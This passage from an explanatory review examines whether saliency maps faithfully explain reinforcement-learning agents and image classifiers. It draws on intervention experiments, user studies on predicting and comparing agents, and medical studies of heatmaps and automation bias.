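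If these numbers reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the first group more. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, let the agents play, and measured:

relative change = (score in the altered game − normal score) / normal score

A value of −1 means the agent scored nothing. The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels. None of the agents did noticeably worse, so the earlier drops in score didn't come simply from changing part of the picture.

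Beylier and colleagues then looked for the cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences in a "replay buffer" and learn from them repeatedly, which they suspected gives too much weight to particular brick patterns. They trained new agents with buffers holding between 100 and one million experiences. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of the saliency from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and each result is an average over only three agents.

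One experiment used a version of Pong with two balls to test whether saliency predicts which ball an agent goes for. Some agents earned points only from the first ball, while others also got a reward each time they hit the second. Each agent played 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still sometimes went for it, and it had also kept some saliency in their maps.

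Beylier and colleagues' evidence from a simulated arm is weaker. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents relied more on the arm's sense of its own position than on vision, and the researchers suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. They trained ten new agents with buttons that moved around, and these agents' maps gave the buttons significantly more saliency. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from different agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the explanation directly.

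These experiments test simpler claims than the one about tunnels. Recolouring the bricks shows that an agent depends on how they look, but not whether it represents a tunnel or aims at one. Beylier and colleagues also have to name the objects in advance, and they acknowledge that this can hide relationships such as distance and speed. In A2C and PPO agents, the saliency numbers come from a layer that feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so only the tests of behaviour can show whether an object affects these agents' actions.

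They repeated their main comparisons with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, and found similar differences between algorithms. But the methods differed in how much saliency they gave the objects overall. In the custom Pong games, all three gave more than 60% of the saliency to the background, while relevance propagation gave more to the objects. Percentages that cover only the named objects don't show this difference.

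### A no-fly zone that never moved

Not everyone has adopted such tests. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a book chapter they posted online in July 2026, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer a simulated aircraft past a circular no-fly zone. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or flies straight on. Its input is six numbers rather than an image, so it isn't a vision-based agent. The numbers are the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency map is a bar chart of the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each number.

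Mehmeti and colleagues drew these charts for one sample flight of about 315 steps, which they divided into phases. The restricted zone's coordinates were most salient between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, which they described as "heightened awareness" of it. Near the end, the distance from the target was most salient, and they inferred that the agent's focus had shifted to reaching its goal. They cited Greydanus and colleagues but not Atrey and colleagues, and they didn't test any of these interpretations by intervention.

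The reading of the zone's coordinates is especially doubtful. Mehmeti and colleagues describe a zone centred at (20, 20), with no mention of moving it in training. An agent trained this way would receive the same two numbers at every step and could not learn what they mean. Suppose that one unit in the network computes:

w × (zone's x-coordinate) + b

One agent might have w = 1 and b = 0, and another might have w = 0 and b = 20. Since the coordinate is always 20, the unit outputs 20 in both cases. If the two networks are otherwise identical, both aircraft fly the same route. But the gradient through this unit is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second, so a saliency map could suggest that only the first agent takes the zone into account.

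The agent avoids the zone, but it may only have learned which of the aircraft's positions lead to a penalty. Moving the zone a few miles to one side and giving the agent the new coordinates would test this. An agent that uses the coordinates should change its route, while one that has only learned where not to fly would keep avoiding the old location and might fly through the new zone.

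## Do the maps help people understand and compare agents?

Most people who see a heatmap will not run experiments to check their interpretation of it. The map helps them only if it gives them a more accurate idea of the agent than watching it play would. Researchers have tested this by asking volunteers to spot a flawed agent, predict an agent's next move, describe its strategy or choose the better of two agents. The clearest gain was in spotting a flaw, but the researchers had planted that flaw and made it easy to see. In the other tasks, the gains were small, inconsistent or absent.

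### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two of their Breakout agents, one that copied an expert's moves from hint pixels and one that had to rely on the game itself. The students first watched both agents without maps and answered multiple-choice questions about them. They then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. One question asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

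| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on the game | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that copied the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the sound agent rose from 11 to 18. Students generally said they had switched because the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

Every student saw the videos without maps first, and no separate group watched them twice without maps. Some students might have changed their minds just from watching again, or because being asked the same question twice suggested that their first answer was wrong. The flaw was also unusually easy to see. Even so, 13 of the 31 students didn't choose the sound agent after seeing the maps.

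The students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the agent that copied the hints, 67.7% named the ball before they saw the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards. For the agent that did not copy hints, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think it fell because the maps showed the agent tracking the ball, the paddle and the bricks together. If so, the maps made one main feature clear only for the agent that copied the hints.

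### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues tested their object maps on 40 people, using clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip twice and judged whether three maps came from it. The wrong maps came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they improved with practice.

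Matching a map to a clip doesn't require understanding the agent, so in a second task participants had to predict its next move. Each clip stopped just before an important decision. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw object maps of the same three frames. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the map group 58.0%, but the difference was not significant.

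This compares maps with screenshots, so it doesn't show what a map adds to a screenshot. The map group had watched the clip, but their three images didn't show the maze or make clear what the objects were.

The averages were similar, but the results varied widely between clips. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. It continued down, as 60% of the map group expected, whereas 75% of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry. The map group did significantly better on one other clip, and the screenshot group on another. Iyer and colleagues suggest working out in advance which situations people misjudge from the screen alone, and using maps there.

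### Describing how the agent decides

A person might understand an agent's priorities without being able to predict every move. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both abilities, and compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation called reward decomposition. This splits each Q-value into the kinds of reward that the agent expects:

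Q(a) = sum over reward types c of Q_c(a)

Suppose an agent can attack a fort or a tank. For the fort, it expects to gain 120 points from damage to the enemy and lose 30 from damage to a friendly city, so the Q-value is 90. For the tank, it expects to gain 80 points and lose none. The Q-values show only that the agent slightly prefers the fort. A bar chart of the expected gains and losses for each action can also show that the agent accepts damage to the city in return for a larger gain.

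Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four parts of the game map each turn. The agent's input was a stack of seven image-like grids showing, for example, where the enemies were and how much health each object had. The saliency software changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured the effect on each part of the Q-value.

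Anderson and colleagues assigned 124 people who had never taken an AI course to see saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's attack before seeing what it did and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct points.

Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The improvement for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the maps had no effect. The group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005).

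The two explanations also led people to notice different things. Only eight participants noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected these penalties because of a flaw in its training, during which it had sometimes attacked friends at random and learned to expect that this would continue. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of them had seen maps, but this is weaker evidence for the maps because about half of all participants had seen them.

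Neither explanation consistently improved predictions. Participants had to predict each move before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier moves. A map of an earlier decision may not help much, because it doesn't provide a rule for predicting the next one.

Too much information could also make predictions worse. In three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both explanations was the least accurate and the group that saw neither was the most accurate. One participant who saw both found it "confusing all around" to work out the main factor. The group that saw both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

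### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues reported a much larger benefit in a chess study. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 good club players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods, including their own, SARFA, which is designed to highlight only what matters for the chosen move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
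| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method were marginally better than no map, but their own figures show that players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with these maps as without a map. They found that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the solution.

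This study shows that a map can help or hinder someone looking for a good move, but it is weaker evidence of whether the players understood the chess program. The program's move was meant to be the solution, so a map of the pieces behind that move was a hint. A grandmaster could have drawn an even better hint without knowing anything about the program. To test understanding, the researchers could have asked players to predict the program's move in positions where it makes a mistake. A good explanation of the program should help players predict the mistake, whereas a good hint about chess would lead them to the wrong answer.

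### Which moments to show

Someone who wants to know how an agent plays can't watch every game, so a researcher has to choose which moments to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether this choice matters more than adding maps. They used strategy summaries, which are short videos of an agent in carefully selected situations. Their method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, looks for moments when the choice of action matters most to the agent:

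importance of a state = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value

If the best action at a junction has a Q-value of 50 and the next best has 10, the importance is 40. In an empty corridor, where the two values might be 30 and 29, the importance is 1. The software selects states with high importance and skips those that look too similar to ones it has already chosen. Since the Q-values are the agent's own predictions, a summary could leave out a dangerous moment if those predictions don't reflect the danger.

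Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game rewards, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They assigned 133 people recruited online to four groups. Two groups saw five important moments from each agent's play, and the other two saw moments picked at random. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps, made by a version of relevance propagation and laid over the video in green.

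Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the one that scored higher. Huber and colleagues used this choice to measure whether people's trust was appropriate.

| | Random moments | Random moments + maps | Important moments | Important moments + maps |
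|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Average score for selecting objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the object task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Showing important moments made a large difference. It significantly improved the object scores and satisfaction, both with and without maps, and the choice of agent when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve any of these measures. The increase in correct choices from 54% to 65% came closest (p = 0.062), but maps added almost nothing once participants saw important moments.

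When the moments shown were chosen at random, the group with maps scored about half as much on the object task as the group without. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which gave p = 0.965. A test for harm would give about 0.035, so the maps may have made people worse at this task, although the researchers had not planned that test.

The results for written descriptions were slightly more encouraging. When participants saw important moments, adding maps raised their average score for describing the agents' strategies from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), close to the marginal result of Anderson and colleagues. The gain came mainly from participants noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. The important moments were more useful for working out what each agent pursued, such as power pills.

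This division makes sense if the agents mostly used nearby pixels to decide where to go, whatever their goal. An agent whose goal is to collect power pills needs the positions of the walls and ghosts, and so does one whose goal is to survive. Faithful maps for the two agents could then look much the same, and a viewer would have to watch their behaviour to tell them apart.

Participants also made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers in the object task mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was even smaller when they compared agents. Some complained that the highlighting was hard to see in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency covered many areas. They took this as a sign that it was considering more information, although it had not yet learned which information mattered.

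Experience with AI might help people avoid such mistakes. Participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose agents more accurately with maps than without. However, only 17 of them completed that task, with four or five in each group. That is too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the result justifies another study.

### Other explanations of the same kind of agent

Later studies gave participants similar tasks with other explanations, which helps show whether the earlier tasks were too hard. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Their participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent preferred. One study, with 127 people, used agents that drove on a simulated highway, and the other, with 159 people, used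 Ms. Pac-Man agents. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, while choosing important moments to show participants helped only in Ms. Pac-Man.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars had an advantage in this task because they directly display the information needed to answer the question. But reward bars require an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, so a developer may have to train a new agent to use them.

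In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) instead showed participants counterfactual images, which are frames altered to change the agent's action. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour but would take the direct route without the ghost, the ghost is a likely reason for the detour. Participants studied three Pac-Man agents and got a point for each agent whose most important object they identified. The 30 people who saw only the original frames averaged 0.80 points, while the 23 who also saw the counterfactual images averaged 1.65.

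In the researchers' rough comparison across studies, participants got 37% of the possible score with saliency maps, about half with counterfactual images and 60% with reward decomposition. The exact gaps mean little because the studies differed in their agents, participants and scoring. But the results suggest that people without special training can learn about an agent's priorities from a suitable explanation.

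Better understanding still didn't help people choose the right agent for a task. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. An agent that takes risks can score more by hunting ghosts after a power pill turns them blue, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most. A perfect explanation of both agents' priorities would not correct that assumption.

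### Guessing what the agent wants

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Then they showed 100 people a game frame with an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

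| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Saliency maps did no better than guessing. The sentence describing the next action did little better, so part of the difficulty must be inferring a long-term goal from one decision. An agent that moves left past a row of dots could be trying to eat them or to get away from a ghost. The video had an advantage because it showed what the agent did over time.

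With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, people most often answered that its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect certain objects to matter for certain goals, while the network may rely on different ones. If so, a map can lead many people to the same wrong answer.

People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that they didn't check during the survey whether people were still paying attention. The study also had no group that saw the frames without any explanation, so it can't show whether saliency maps made people's guesses better or worse than the frames alone.

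### Ratings and results

In the study by Towers and colleagues, people rated their understanding of the video and the sentence almost equally, although they answered nearly twice as many questions correctly with the video. They said they understood the reward forecast least, but it was the second most useful. Other studies also found a mismatch between people's ratings and their performance. Reward bars made participants in Septon and colleagues' study more accurate but not much more satisfied. In the counterfactual study, the better-informed group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations.

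Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions but not whether an explanation helps them do anything. They call for tasks with observable results, such as finding the fault in an agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, then asked them to identify why an agent had failed. The explanations were not heatmaps, but the same design would work for them.

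Some recent papers still rely on ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with graphs of causes and effects, asked participants whether they understood the agents and could anticipate their next moves. The average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.75, which the paper takes as evidence that the explanations were highly effective and inspired strong trust. But people who believe they can anticipate an agent's moves may still predict them wrongly. *ReShap* (2026), which tests policies that people can read directly, asks participants both to work out the agent's action from the policy and to rate their trust. Its trust ratings would be more informative if the researchers compared them with how well each agent played.

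### Why agreement is a poor test of a map

Saliency maps have helped people most in finding where an agent gets its information when the source was a small part of the screen, such as the hint pixels or the area around Pac-Man. The maps don't show what the agent does with that information, which people also need to know to predict its move or identify its goal. People tend to guess based on what they would do themselves.

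A viewer who already expects the agent to play sensibly learns little from a map that highlights what a sensible player would look at, and may approve of the map and stop looking for other explanations. The map in Iyer and colleagues' cherry example was useful because it pointed away from the move that most people expected. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that people's predictions were worst when the agent's choice went against their intuitions, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

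A viewer can also agree with a map and completely misunderstand the agent. Suppose a map is bright over a ghost just before Pac-Man turns a corner. A viewer who expects the agent to avoid ghosts will find the map convincing. But the ghost could be just as bright for an agent whose goal is to lose a life, because it has to locate the ghost to run into it.

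## Do heatmaps make people trust a system more than it deserves?

People who misread a heatmap may just get a wrong idea of how a system works, but the danger is greater if the map also persuades them to accept a wrong decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice because it came from a machine. Most studies of heatmaps and automation bias come from medicine, where software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides whether to accept it. Their results conflict. One found that radiologists followed wrong advice half as often when they had heatmaps, another found no difference in errors, and a third found that the effect depended on whether the explanation looked medically sound.

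### How a map could create false trust

Suppose a driving system approaches a crossing, and its supervisor sees a heatmap that is bright over a pedestrian. The supervisor already considers the pedestrian the most important thing in view, so the map seems to confirm that the car has noticed the danger and will stop. The supervisor then turns to another screen, but the car may still drive on even if the network responds to those pixels.

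The mistake begins with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what you already believe. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, warn that ambiguous post-hoc explanations can unintentionally encourage this bias. They add that someone could exploit it on purpose by presenting a decision as if it rested on an acceptable feature that played no part. In both cases, the user gets what Glanois and colleagues call a "specious" explanation.

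A sensible-looking map can still be some evidence that a decision is right. How much depends on how often such maps also accompany wrong decisions:

odds that the decision is right, after seeing a sensible map = odds beforehand × (share of right decisions with sensible maps / share of wrong decisions with sensible maps)

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. If 80% of its right decisions and 60% of its wrong ones come with sensible-looking maps, seeing such a map should raise a viewer's confidence from 70% to about 76%. If 80% of its wrong decisions also come with sensible-looking maps, confidence should stay at 70%. In either case, a viewer who becomes 90% sure trusts the system too much.

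A heatmap might also make people trust a system more even if they hardly look at it. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) describe in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* how the presence of a complex explanation can make advice seem sound. They also suggest that busy people may use an explanation selectively to justify a decision they already intended to make.

Eye tracking offers some evidence that people check less when software seems to have checked already. In a mammogram study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the software failed to point out a cancer, and readers spent less time looking at these cases. A related meeting abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports a much smaller change when the software flagged something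 that wasn't cancer. The average fixation, or pause of the eyes on one spot, lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI. These results show that advice can reduce checking, but not whether heatmaps do, because the software marked suspicious regions without using saliency maps.

### What a study has to compare

To show that heatmaps cause false trust, a study needs cases in which the system is wrong, because following correct advice is not a mistake. It also needs a condition without the map, because people follow some wrong advice anyway. This invented example shows how often people might agree with a system's advice under three conditions:

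| | Agree when advice is right | Agree when advice is wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| Map A | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Map B | 85% | 25% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the advice is right 70% of the time and that rejecting wrong advice counts as a correct decision. Map A makes people agree more often whether or not the advice is right. This increases automation bias, but overall accuracy rises because most of the advice is right. Map B helps people tell right advice from wrong. Both maps would look helpful in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

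The same problem affects studies that report only a benefit from advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which doctors who weren't radiologists read chest X-rays significantly more accurately after receiving annotated AI advice. But people would also improve if they blindly followed advice that was mostly correct.

### Pathologists' ratings of seven explanations

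*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) studied how people who work in pathology respond to explanations of AI, using the example of a tool that counts tumour cells stained for Ki-67, a marker of how fast a tumour is growing. According to the Masaryk University lecture slides *Explainable AI (In medical image processing)*, the questionnaire had 25 respondents: 12 consultants, 6 researchers, 4 pathologists in training and 3 technicians.

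The respondents rated seven sample explanations, which Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a listing of the study's public code, describes individually. Two were saliency maps. One highlighted the pixels that mattered most for classifying a single selected cell, and the other did the same for all the positive classifications in a region. The other five were:

- a display of the features that contributed most to positive classifications;
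- typical examples of positive and negative cells;
- a series of generated images that changed gradually from negative to positive;
- generated images that varied in two ways at once;
- a display of the cells the tool was least sure about.

Pathologists answered four rating questions about each explanation, covering how intelligible, informative and valuable it was. Their answers measure how they perceived the explanations, not whether they relied on the tool when its counts were wrong. The study also didn't test an agent, since the tool classifies cells and takes no actions.

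The abstract describes "challenging dilemmas" for developers and proposes principles for safer designs. It does not report that explanations make pathologists trust AI too much, though the title might suggest such a finding.

Plass and colleagues, including Evans, suggest a display that would make wrong counts easier to find. The tool would mark every tumour cell it had counted as positive or negative, and the pathologist could click on any mistakes. These marks would let the pathologist check the count itself, whereas a saliency map shows only which pixels influenced it.

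In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked 15 pathologists at one German hospital to rate five kinds of heatmap for a tool that grades prostate cancer. Most found the heatmaps helpful, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, got the best ratings. Manz and colleagues conclude that such explanations can make AI more useful and better accepted, but their questionnaires also measured only perceived usefulness.

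Heatmaps don't always convince people. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), which tested another pathology tool, found that in some cases the saliency maps failed to explain what the tool had detected. Some maps scattered highlights across the evidence and others concentrated them in the wrong place, which confused users. A confusing map may waste a pathologist's time, but it is less likely than a neat one to create false trust.

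### The same trust in three kinds of map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and understanding. The study analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw one kind of saliency map for an image classifier. In each of 12 rounds, they studied three photographs of one kind of object and the map for each. They then estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

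| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Trust hardly varied between the groups. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps didn't trust the maps or the classifier significantly more, even though they estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and predicted its successes and failures significantly better than the LIME group.

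The result for guided backpropagation is the most worrying. People trusted its maps about as much as Grad-CAM's, even though its maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights. The method also did best on four of Kares and colleagues' seven mathematical measures of map quality, so a developer who relied on those scores might have chosen it.

After reading instructions and working through two examples, 96% of the participants agreed that they had developed a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. In the main task, they got 37% to 40% of their predictions wrong, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Their confidence poorly reflected how well they could use the maps.

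This still doesn't show that the maps caused false trust. Every participant saw maps, so nobody knows how much they would have trusted the classifier without them. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies found that explanations increased trust, compared with no explanation or a randomly generated one. Neither developers nor critics can assume that adding a heatmap will make people trust a system more.

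### When the explanation looks right and the advice is wrong

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, included both wrong advice and a condition without explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were mostly not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each with a suggested finding such as pneumonia. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions for each person, so practice should not favour any of them.

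Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Written explanations were therefore the clearer source of automation bias, and adding a heatmap reduced it.

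The effect of a heatmap depended on what it showed. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| | Medically better explanation | Medically worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | convincing | confusing |
| Wrong advice | misleading | revealing |

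In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations got high ratings and participants tended to agree with it. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

In the misleading and confusing cases combined, heatmaps made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did. This figure includes both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so it doesn't measure false trust alone. In the convincing and revealing cases, a heatmap with a written explanation made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation did, and 4.5 points more accurate than a heatmap alone.

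The radiologists judged whether the explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful to the model. A faithful heatmap can also mislead. Suppose a classifier relies on a real shadow in the lung but mistakes pneumonia for bleeding. A faithful map would highlight the shadow, and a doctor who saw the right area highlighted might accept the wrong diagnosis.

Kayser and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that heatmaps are generally persuasive. Participants ranked the system with heatmaps last on average, slightly below the one with no explanation. They thought it was 17% less accurate than the system with written explanations, although the same classifier gave the advice in every condition. They also took slightly longer with a heatmap than with no explanation (39.6 versus 36.0 seconds per X-ray). Some of the extra time must have gone into reading the map, but nothing suggests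 that the map made people rush.

### Two studies of mammograms

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues looked for the same effect in radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists scored each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They could click to see an AI suggestion, which was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. One group had no explanation of the suggestions, another could open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as density and shape.

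Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across this experiment and a companion one on attitudes to AI, radiologists scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder, which could explain some of that gap. But the radiologists' errors also tended to match the AI's in size and direction, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

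The study is only weak evidence that heatmaps have no effect. The two experiments divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Also, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the areas most likely to look diseased, rather than generating them from a model. These maps may have been more medically sensible than computed ones, and they had no connection with how the wrong suggestions arose.

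The strongest evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, first without AI, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but believable. In some cases the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and in others they decided first and could then revise their decision.

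| | AI advice alone | AI advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct decision to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

These are large reductions in errors, not in ratings of trust, and they appeared whether the advice came first or second. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, with automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. The radiologists do not seem to have simply started ignoring the AI. On the examinations with unaltered advice, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. If heatmaps generally led people to accept whatever a system suggested, errors should have increased.

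The main weakness is the order of the conditions. AuntMinnieEurope describes them as sequential and mentions no radiologists who saw the heatmaps before the advice without them. Before they saw the heatmaps, the radiologists had already read the same examinations twice and seen the faulty advice. The sessions were at least a month apart, which should have weakened their memory of individual cases, but they may still have learned that the AI was often wrong. Showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third would separate the effect of the maps from that of practice.

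The estimated benefit is also smaller in the statistical model than in the raw counts. After adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, rather than to the raw figure of 17.8%. That would still be a substantial improvement, but its size is uncertain because the study included only six radiologists at one hospital.

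The way the researchers created the errors, by altering the recommendation after the AI had produced it, may also have helped. If the heatmap came from the unaltered model, it might not have matched the false recommendation. When a model makes its own mistake, the same faulty computation produces both the heatmap and the advice, and the map may look just as convincing as the advice.

Kayser and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be true. A heatmap can help a doctor notice wrong advice when it highlights something the doctor knows is irrelevant, but it can make wrong advice more persuasive when it highlights something reasonable. The overall effect would depend on how often a system's errors come with reasonable-looking maps. In other tasks, the maps may make little difference. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that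 helps diagnose genetic conditions from photographs of faces, found that clinicians performed no better with AI advice and explanations than with AI advice alone. The clinicians also gave the saliency maps low ratings for usefulness.

### Supervising a robot or a car

None of these medical studies tested an agent. The lesson most likely to apply to agents is that people judge a map against their own idea of what matters. A supervisor who sees a heatmap highlight the cup a robot has to pick up will probably be reassured, just as a doctor is when a map highlights a suspicious shadow. But a reassuring map may not change what people do. For example, adding saliency maps to Huber, Weitz and colleagues' Pac-Man videos did not significantly change how well people chose between agents.

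Kayser and colleagues' participants spent about 40 seconds on each X-ray, and the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study spent over a minute on each mammogram. Someone supervising a car may have only a few seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act. A heatmap that helps a radiologist catch an error after careful study might be useless in so little time, or people might use it only as a quick sign that all is well.

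A supervisor watching video also has less time to check each heatmap than a radiologist, who can compare one with a still picture for as long as necessary. The supervisor gets a new map with every frame and has to watch the road or the robot's arm at the same time.

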